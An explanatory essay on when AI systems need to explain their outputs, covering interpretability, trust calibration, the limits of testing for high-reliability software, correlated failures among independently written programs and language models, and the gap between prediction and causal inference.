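# When AI systems need to explain themselves, and why good benchmark scores do not settle trust

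## What is an explanation, and which tasks call for one?

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with explaining, in terms a person can understand, why a system gave a particular output or how it works in general. People need such explanations because engineers build most current systems with machine learning, in which nobody writes down the rules for reaching a decision. Engineers choose a general form of calculation, called a model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The result can be very accurate but impossible for a person to follow. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular model for labelling images, has about 50 million adjustable numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations for each picture.

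Engineers therefore judge these systems mainly by testing them. In a held-out test, they set aside some of the examples before training, then count how often the trained model gets those right. A benchmark is a collection of test sets, with a fixed scoring rule, that a community of researchers agrees to use to compare models on the same tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses roughly this definition, which it takes from earlier work by Raji and colleagues.

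What a held-out test establishes is quite precise. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as the model's expected loss:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input such as a photograph, Y is the right answer, f(X) is the model's output, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between f(X) and Y. The average covers cases from the same source as the training examples, so a good score is evidence about future cases from that source. It is evidence about other cases only to the extent that they resemble these.

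For many tasks, a good benchmark score is all anyone wants, but for others it leaves people with doubts that they can hardly settle without learning how the system arrives at its answers. It is hard to tell which tasks are which.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a system

In everyday speech, almost any clarifying information counts as an explanation, from general instructions for baking a cake to the reasons a particular loan application was refused. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reserves the word for an account of a single decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) allows both local and global explanations. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as a loan refusal, while a global explanation gives general patterns, such as the key features that govern how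 galaxies form. The wider usage is more convenient because people need both kinds. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, and a regulator who suspects the lender of bias wants a global one.

An explanation also needs the right content. Doshi-Velez and colleagues require that it let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the output. She might want to know what the main factors were, whether changing one would have changed the result, or why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Most of these questions involve a comparison, which fits what psychologists have found about how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and reports that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. A full list of everything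 that contributed to a refusal would therefore not help the applicant much, because she wants to know what separated her from the people who got the money.

Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification gives reasons to think a decision is good, and someone can offer one without knowing how the decision came about.

One way to get explanations from a machine-learning system is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its own calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a list of three if-then rules that anyone can apply by hand, using only a person's age and number of past crimes. The list predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 inputs. How easily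 a person can follow a model depends more on its size than its type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The alternative is to leave an unreadable model as it is and use a separate method to produce an explanation afterward. This post-hoc explanation might be a heat map marking the regions of a photograph that most influenced the output, or a sentence of text.

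Post-hoc explanations can misdescribe the calculation they are meant to explain. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe how easily developers can make an explanation plausible without making it faithful. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing sentences, but nothing guarantees that they reflect the model's calculation. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a judge who mistakes such a sentence for the model's reasoning may be worse off than one with no explanation.

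Rudin recommends using interpretable models, whose explanations are the calculation itself. But Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified. They also doubt that anyone will find a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model, since any summary loses information, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. ResNet supports their view, because a list of its ten billion operations completely describes how it labels a picture but is too long for anyone to read.

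### Two classifiers with the same score

An invented example shows what a test score can leave open. A hospital wants software that tells malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, and two suppliers each offer a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The hospital tests both on the same 100 held-out photographs, 50 of malignant lesions and 50 of harmless ones. Each classifier gets 95 right, misses three malignant lesions and raises two false alarms.

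The photographs come from a clinic where doctors laid a small ruler beside lesions that worried them. A ruler appears in 47 of the 50 malignant pictures and in 2 of the 50 harmless ones. Classifier A uses the colour and outline of the lesion. Classifier B answers "malignant" whenever the picture contains a ruler, so it classifies 47 of the malignant pictures and 48 of the harmless ones correctly.

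The hospital then installs the software in a clinic where nobody uses rulers. Of the next 100 patients, ten have a malignant lesion. Classifier A performs about as well as before and misses at most about one of the ten. Classifier B labels every lesion harmless because none of the pictures contains a ruler. It is still right for 90 of the 100 patients, but it misses all ten cancers.

The hospital could have foreseen this if it had known what each classifier computes, but not from the scores alone. A bigger test of the same sort would only have shown the same tie between the two classifiers. A test on photographs without rulers would also have exposed classifier B, but only if someone had suspected the rulers or happened to collect such photographs. An explanation is one way to discover that the rulers might matter.

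D'Amour and colleagues cite a real case similar to this example, a skin-lesion model that depended heavily on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. Their own work concerns ties like the one above, between models that perform equally well on held-out data. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many such models. The engineers then end up with one of them more or less arbitrarily, and even the random numbers at the start of training can determine how the model behaves in new surroundings. They found evidence of this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

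### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Whether the hospital's doctors would be right to trust either classifier depends on what trust is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, which is something particular that people expect of a system, such as getting the diagnosis right in this clinic or doing equally well for patients of every skin colour. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of meeting it. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if she believes it is trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Because trust is a person's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the system, either can exist without the other.

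Under this definition, a person can trust a model only if they have something to lose. Experimenters therefore aren't measuring trust when they ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task where its errors wouldn't harm them.

In the ordinary sense, people rely on an AI system when they act on its output. A doctor may rely on a classifier she doubts because the waiting room is full, and if she accepts a wrong output, she is overrelying on it. Jacovi and Miller, following the philosopher Annette Baier, use "reliance" more narrowly, only for things to which nobody ascribes intentions. People rely on a stool to hold their weight, for example, but do not feel betrayed if it breaks. Jacovi and Miller prefer to speak of trust in AI because users tend to ascribe intentions to AI systems, whether or not the systems have any.

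*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reports that researchers commonly think trust should follow trustworthiness. They call a close match between the two calibration. Justified trust is stricter, because it must rest on properties the system has and would fall if the system lacked them. Jacovi and Miller define it with a causal test, which changes the system's capacity to keep the contract and checks whether the person's trust changes too. They call such trust "warranted" because sociologists already use "justified" for trust that nobody betrayed, which depends on how things turned out.

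Their example of trust that fails the test is a user who trusts a system because its interface looks good. She may well turn out to be right, since well-funded systems tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But if somebody made the model worse and left the interface alone, she would trust the system just as much.

The two skin-lesion classifiers are a harder case. A doctor who trusts classifier A because it scored 95 per cent would trust classifier B just as much, although only one of them can do the job in her clinic. Her trust has some basis, since a cruder fault that lowered the test score would have weakened it. But it is unjustified with respect to this fault, even if the classifier she uses happens to be A. Her trust is justified under a narrower contract, which requires the classifier only to be right about photographs from the clinic with the rulers.

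A human doctor may win trust by citing respectable studies in support of a diagnosis, or by having a long record of correct ones. Jacovi and Miller apply both to machines. The counterpart of the cited studies is a reasoning process that the user understands and that agrees with her own idea of how such decisions should be made. She needs both parts, because a layperson who can follow every branch of a small decision tree for an expert problem gains no grounds for trust if she doesn't know what good reasoning about the problem looks like. The counterpart of the long record is evaluation, where trusting the system means trusting the test. This trust requires that the test cases resemble future ones, that the resemblance last, and that the score measure what the contract specifies. The test with the rulers does not meet the first requirement.

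Explanations can help even when a model is poor. Jacovi and Miller imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time. An explanation showing that the model is right more often about some groups of applicants than others would not change its accuracy, but it would help a loan officer judge when to believe it.

### Incompleteness

Evaluation can justify trust under the right conditions, and an account of when people need explanations has to say when those conditions fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim begin their account with systems that are exempt. Ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance systems all compute their output without human intervention, and nobody requires an explanation from them. This may be because unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem so well, and validated the solution so thoroughly in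 real applications, that they trust the system's decisions even though it is imperfect.

The words "in real applications" set a demanding standard. A model that tops a benchmark on the day of its release has been tested, but it has no record in use. Its developers would have to appeal to the other exemption or wait until the model has such a record.

Outside the exemptions, explanation is needed because of what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness in the formalisation of the problem, meaning that the system's stated objective and tests do not capture everything people want from it. Training cannot aim at a goal that the objective omits, and testers cannot tell from the score whether the system meets it. Lipton had reached much the same view a year earlier, arguing that people ask for interpretability when a model's test performance does not match the real consequences of using it. His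 example is hiring software, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although engineers typically cannot optimise directly for the last two.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position from several sensors may be quite uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. The skin-lesion test has both problems. With 95 right out of 100, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 89 to about 98 per cent, and a larger sample would reduce this uncertainty. The incompleteness shows in classifier B's dependence on rulers, which the interval does not cover because it holds only for photographs like the ones in the test. In the second clinic, B detects none of the cancers, and nobody could have worked out the chance of that from the test results.

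Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five scenarios in which a problem is incomplete in their sense. One is science, where the goal is knowledge. Nobody can fully state what knowledge is, so the best that scientists can do is ask for explanations and convert those into knowledge. Another is safety, where engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system such as a semi-autonomous car may fail, and may not recognise every undesirable output when they see one.

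Ethical goals, such as ruling out discrimination, can call for an explanation because the idea of a fair loan decision may be too abstract to write into a program. Even if engineers protect the groups they think of, they cannot guard in advance against a bias nobody has thought of. For example, people discovered gender bias in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that a model learns from text, only after the model had learned them.

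A fourth source of trouble is a mismatch of objectives, where the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical program may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. A car engineer may study engine data with a model that predicts breakdowns, although her goal is to build a better car. Finally, two aims may compete, such as privacy and accurate prediction. Even when both are well defined, the trade-off between them may not be fully known, and people may have to decide case by case.

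These scenarios are illustrations, unsupported by experiments. The criterion is also imprecise. Hardly any real task is completely formalised, and Doshi-Velez and Kim do not say how large a gap must be before it matters, or how long a record a problem needs to count as well studied. They claim less for explanation than enthusiasts sometimes do, presenting it as one way of making the gaps visible, so a critic could object that other ways may work as well or better.

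### Why high stakes do not decide the matter

A simpler rule would consider only the stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) comes close to this. It says the field developed on low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, and recommends aiming for an interpretable model in high-stakes decisions, where even one false negative may be too many. Rudin takes a similar position.

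The rule is often right, but it can fail in both directions. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt collision avoidance from needing an explanation, though its stakes are about as high as they get. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that even a fairly minor harm can call for an explanation if there is strong reason to suspect an error. They describe three conditions under which society expects a decision-maker to explain: the decision affected somebody else, knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and there is reason to think it was or will be one. None of the three is decisive alone, and a strong case on one can make up for a weak case on another.

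They give an example from medicine, where newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors do not. The experienced doctors' patients are no less ill, but these doctors are less likely to make mistakes, and the time they would spend explaining is more valuable.

In practice, the rule about stakes and the criterion of incompleteness mostly lead to the same recommendation, because Rudin draws mainly on health care, criminal justice, electricity supply and credit, where the stated objective seldom covers everything people care about. The two differ on a high-stakes system with a long and good record. For such a system, the record should count for more than the stakes, as long as the conditions of use stay the same.

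Considering consequences and incompleteness together gives three kinds of task in which a test score is likely to be insufficient. This grouping follows from Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument, though they do not sort tasks this way.

Some tasks call for an explanation because mistakes can do serious harm and no test covers every way of failing. Diagnosis, driving, bail and lending are examples. So are most cases involving safety, ethics or competing aims, since a failure that the system's objective left out may harm someone.

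A task also calls for an explanation when its output is an inferred relationship, such as that a gene contributes to a disease or that a tax reduced smoking. A held-out test measures prediction, and a model can predict well from an association that isn't causal. The scientist seeking knowledge and the engineer with her engine data both have tasks of this kind.

The remaining kind is new reasoning, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a plan for a situation without precedent. Such reasoning can't already have been validated in use, because an argument with a long record would no longer be new. Most of the papers behind these definitions date from 2016 to 2020 and deal mainly with systems that classify, score or predict. They offer little about machines that write long arguments, but the criterion still applies to those machines.

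### The criterion at work on five tasks

Postal sorting is the easiest case, because both exemptions apply. If a machine misreads a postcode, a letter arrives late. The objective is to read the digits the sender wrote, which is about as complete as an objective can be, and a postal worker can settle any doubtful case by looking at the envelope.

Errors in aircraft collision avoidance kill people, so a system can be exempt from explaining itself only if it has been well validated. Engineers can express the main objective, keeping aircraft apart, in distances and times, which helps with validation. But Doshi-Velez and Kim assert that the problem is well enough studied without citing a record to support this. A record for one system also would not transfer to another. If engineers replaced an established system with a newly trained neural network, the exemption would not apply until the network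 had its own record.

A refused loan does far less damage than a mid-air collision, but it still calls for an explanation, whether or not the law requires one. The bank can measure how well its model predicts default, but that doesn't show whether the model is fair or whether it used something it should have ignored. The applicant also has good reason to ask, because the decision affects her, she can act on the answer by correcting an error or paying off a debt, and she may have grounds for suspicion, for instance if the lender never checked her credit report. She needs a local explanation of why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, which is the form Miller describes. The explanation also has to be faithful, because a plausible but false one would lead her to correct the wrong thing.

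Suppose a system proposes an existing heart drug as a treatment for a nerve disease. Its developers have tested it on known pairs of drugs and diseases, and it scored well. We can conclude that the model has learned associations, but Lipton warns that these may not reflect causes, since an unobserved factor may lie behind both sides. At best, they suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment. An explanation is most useful at this stage, because a laboratory can follow up only a few proposals. If a pharmacologist learns that one proposal rests on a plausible biochemical pathway and another on which hospitals happen to prescribe the drug, she knows which to test first. The explanation does not establish that the drug works. That takes a clinical trial, which can succeed even if the mechanism remains unknown. A low score can also mislead. Jacovi and Miller note that a model may be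 useless for classifying medical samples and still reveal correlations worth investigating.

A machine-written proof differs from other outputs because it is itself a piece of reasoning. If the proof is complete, everything a mathematician needs to check it is on the page, and how the system found it doesn't affect whether it holds. If the proof is in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that tests each step against fixed logical rules) can establish that the conclusion follows. The problem of correctness is then fully formalised, but the formal problem doesn't cover whether the formal statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind, or whether they learn from the proof why the theorem is true. If the proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, a human reader has to check it. A run of correct proofs from the same system may encourage her to start reading, but she still has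 to check each step, since one false step is enough to invalidate the argument.

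## Why is testing not enough where faults are costly?

A task has a low tolerance for faults if even rare errors do serious harm, as they do in flight control. Proving by tests alone that errors are rare enough can take impractically long. Engineers tend to install spares for such tasks, which gives the system "fault tolerance" in another sense, the ability to keep working when one of its parts fails. Spares seem to avoid the need for such long tests, but the calculation in their favour assumes that the parts fail independently, and often they don't.

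### What a faultless test proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in use, and testers draw n test cases at random from the same source. The system passes any one test with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. An unreliable system can get lucky, so even a perfect score leaves some failure rates possible. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably believable, testers can look for the p at which a perfect score would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

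(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. A screening program with that rate would misclassify 3,000 of every million people it examined.

An advantage of testing is that the bound requires no knowledge of how the system works. But it requires that somebody knows the right answer to each test case and, as with the skin-lesion photographs, that the test cases resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the second point about ordinary software. They argue that a program's reliability can only mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for converting a figure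 measured in one environment into a figure for another.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Littlewood and Strigini describe the civil aircraft requirement as the most frequently quoted. It allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, they calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

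By the formula above, showing that a system meets this requirement takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of running without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about 340 years. More ordinary requirements are also hard to verify by testing. Suppose human drivers cause one death for every 100 million miles. A developer would have to drive its cars about 300 million miles without a death to show by road testing alone that they were no worse, and would have to start again, or nearly so, after any significant software change.

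Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a slightly stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

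They find an exception for systems that receive only one input a day. If engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. The exception doesn't cover flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs every second. Many AI systems come closer, since a developer can run a classifier on stored photographs much faster than patients arrive. But the developer then runs short of cases with known answers. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the developer would need three million correctly labelled photographs, representative of future patients, and the classifier would have to get every one right.

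Littlewood and Strigini show that repairing each fault as it appears, and extrapolating from the improvement, brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, after the 40th failure the total time on test was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after the 130th it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that the last fault engineers would have to remove to make the programs reliable enough would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

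Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and this could in principle make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini treat such knowledge as prior belief, in the Bayesian sense of a probability that a person revises as evidence comes in. They first consider someone who begins with no opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, she should believe that the system will survive a further t hours with probability

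t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor starts with no strong belief about a system's reliability, a test of 1,000 hours without a failure gives her even odds that the system will last another 1,000, and about a one in a thousand chance that it will last another million. To finish that test believing the system has even odds of lasting a million hours, she essentially has to believe it before she starts. The record of the company or the design method doesn't support so strong a belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, a similar calculation gives the eleventh attempt an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is too low when passengers' lives depend on the system.

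All of this applies whatever the software does, and the people who write safety standards accept it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

The argument is weaker when the required reliability is more modest. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. If doctors miss one malignant lesion in twenty, a few thousand well-chosen photographs can show whether a classifier does better. Testing is inadequate when people demand a very low failure rate, and that demand depends not only on how serious an error is but also on how often the system will run and how well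 the alternative performs.

### Redundancy and shared causes

If nobody can show that a single system fails less than once in a million cases, perhaps engineers can combine two channels that each need a much weaker guarantee. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 cases, and the whole system fails only if both do. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million cases (0.001 × 0.001), and a few thousand tests of each channel are enough to justify the 1-in-1,000 figure.

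Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a faulty sensor that feeds them the same wrong reading. This shared cause occurs once in 10,000 cases and makes both channels fail every time. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million cases, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as the engineers calculated. A third channel fed by the same sensor would not help. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

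Testing can't establish that the parts fail independently at the low failure rates required of extremely reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together less than once in a billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. Testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. They would be tempted to conclude that the versions were independent, and would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Tests can refute independence only when joint failures are common enough to observe.

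### Programs that fail together

It can be reasonable to assume that physical parts fail independently if each has its own power supply and housing. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, and a copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program for the same job and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs.

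Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each independently wrote a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depends on fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. By the formula above, this guarantees a failure rate below about 1.5 per cent, and the programs were much better than that. On a million further tests, six never failed and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent.

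But two or more of the programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests if they failed independently. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed together. The students' similar training doesn't seem to explain this, since all the common faults Knight and Leveson had found at that stage involved programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

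Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. They had drawn cautious conclusions from one small problem, saying that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. This holds even if the programmers never influence one another.

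Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 tests. More than half of these 48 programs never failed on the million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

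Ron and colleagues still regard voting as worthwhile. They tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this gain came from outvoting the occasional very bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed only 419. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and at the 95th percentile failures fell only from 429 to 419.

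*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of different problems. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. If one program fails F₁ of T tests, another fails F₂, and their failures are independent, both should fail on about F₁F₂/T tests. On average, about two thirds of the pairs for a problem failed together significantly more often than this, and the excess was greater on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. Majority votes among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have brought. Mixing models helped somewhat, but rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

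### Language models that agree on the wrong answer

Language models share errors outside programming too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs.

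The comparison with random choice is a little unfair to the models. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so two people who both answer wrongly would presumably also agree more than a third of the time. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the true answer would then count as making the same mistake. But a tempting option is itself a shared cause of error, and the source of the agreement makes little difference to someone who relies on several models to catch each other's errors.

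More recent work suggests the problem has persisted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes a similar effect among seventeen models that answer questions about pictures. Five of them belonged to one family, and on some questions they made the same error and outvoted the best model, which was right. A weighted vote still beat the best model overall, by 0.4 percentage points.

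Adding more models doesn't remove the difficulty. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that, in a simple mathematical model of shared errors, a committee keeps making some mistakes however many members it has. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that the accuracy of any scheme for picking one model's answer can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right.

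Measuring how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to find that limit. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. In another case, each model is wrong alone on one of the first three questions, and all three are wrong on the fourth. In both cases every model misses two questions and every pair shares exactly one miss, so the pairwise figures are identical. But in the first case every question has at least one model that gets it right, while in the second all three models are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

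Shared errors also affect testing. Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The overestimate tended to be larger when both models came from the same company. A test marked this way can miss the errors that a backup model would also make.

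### What an explanation adds

Counting failures shows that systems fail together, but engineers usually have to look inside the systems to find out why. Ron and colleagues used failure counts to find which of the fifteen launch conditions the programs got wrong, then read the code for those conditions. Most of the trouble came from two conditions that require the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three instead. The two circles are the same for some triangles, but if one angle is greater than 90 degrees, the smallest containing circle is smaller than the other.

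Once testers know this, they can predict where the program will fail. A program that fails on 419 of a million random inputs has about a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, but a tester who knows about the circles can expose the fault with one test, using an obtuse triangle and a suitable radius. Similarly, if the hospital in the earlier example learned that classifier B depends on rulers, it could predict where B would fail. An explanation can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for, though it doesn't give engineers a complete list, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider out of reach.

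An explanation can also reveal a shared cause that is hard to see in the failure counts. Four of Knight and Leveson's programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it goes wrong in borderline cases. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one of them failed on the same test only eight times. Someone with only the test results might have thought the four programs were fairly diverse. If the inputs had included more borderline angles, the programs could have failed together much more often. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found, by inspecting programs by hand, that different patterns of failure often came from the same fault.

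Diagnosis matters most after a failure, because a replacement program from another supplier may have the same fault. In two of Knight and Leveson's programs, the programmers had forgotten one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times as a result and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. An operator who replaced the second with the first would have had more failures. An operator who knew the cause could have repaired either program and checked the rest for the same omission. Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Designers of critical hardware already look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, and Knight and Leveson suggested that software might need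 equivalent techniques.

All these diagnoses relied on programs that a person can read. When fifteen language models choose the same wrong answer about Colombian law, no line of code contains the mistake. Their developers can examine the training data or investigate the calculation with post-hoc methods, but an unfaithful explanation could lead them to fix the wrong thing. The case for explanation as a diagnostic tool is therefore strongest for interpretable models and ordinary software, and weaker for the systems that are hardest to understand.

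An explanation doesn't supply a failure probability either. An engineer who understands the mistake with the circles can work out which triangles will cause a failure, but to estimate how often the system will fail, she also has to observe how often such triangles appear in the radar data. Her estimate would cover only this fault, and faults that nobody has found also contribute to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, perhaps worse than the old one, and the only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, can sometimes rule out whole classes of fault, but it requires a specification precise enough for such a proof.

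## When does a system that infers relationships need to show its grounds?

Flight control tests measure what engineers care about, but engineers can never run enough of them. The problem with testing systems that infer relationships is different, because a held-out test counts correct predictions, while users want to know what causes what, often so they can change something.

A pattern in hospital records can help predict an outcome without causing it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage. This is probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. The missing value therefore helps predict survival, but not ordering the test wouldn't save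 any patients.

### Predicting and explaining

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes predictive modelling, which estimates the value of Y for new cases, from explanatory modelling, which tests a theory that one thing causes another. Shmueli writes the theory as 𝒴 = ℱ(𝒳), where 𝒳 and 𝒴 are concepts such as poverty or anger and ℱ is the causal link between them. Researchers can't measure poverty directly, so they measure something like income and fit a function f to the measured X and Y. An explanatory model needs an f that matches ℱ, but any f that predicts Y well is enough for a predictive model.

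The two aims can conflict even when the theory is true. Shmueli uses a standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error on a new case:

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is random variation that no model can remove. Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and Var(f̂) is the error from estimating the model on a limited sample. A model used for explanation needs low bias, while one used only for prediction can have more bias as long as the total of the three terms is low.

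Suppose a fertiliser raises a field's yield by 0.1 tonnes on average, and the gain varies between fields with a variance of 1. A researcher who estimates the average gain from 25 fields has no bias, but her estimate has a variance of 1/25, or 0.04, so her expected squared error on a new field is 1.04. A colleague who wrongly assumes that the fertiliser does nothing has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, so his expected squared error is 1.01 and he predicts better than she does.

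Observing that X equals x is also different from setting X to x. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X equals x. P(Y | do(X = x)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x. A held-out test can check only estimates of the first, because the test cases come from the same records as the training cases. The two are equal if chance alone decides who gets which value of X, which is why medical researchers randomise their trials. Without randomisation, researchers need assumptions about what causes what to estimate the second, and the data alone can't supply all of them.

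Shmueli observes that social scientists mostly fit regressions to observational data and rely on theory to justify their causal claims. A small regression is about as easy to read as a model can be, but reading its coefficients doesn't show whether the associations are causal.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting death from pneumonia. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's features. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

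The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain that this was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. In a lecture, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner.

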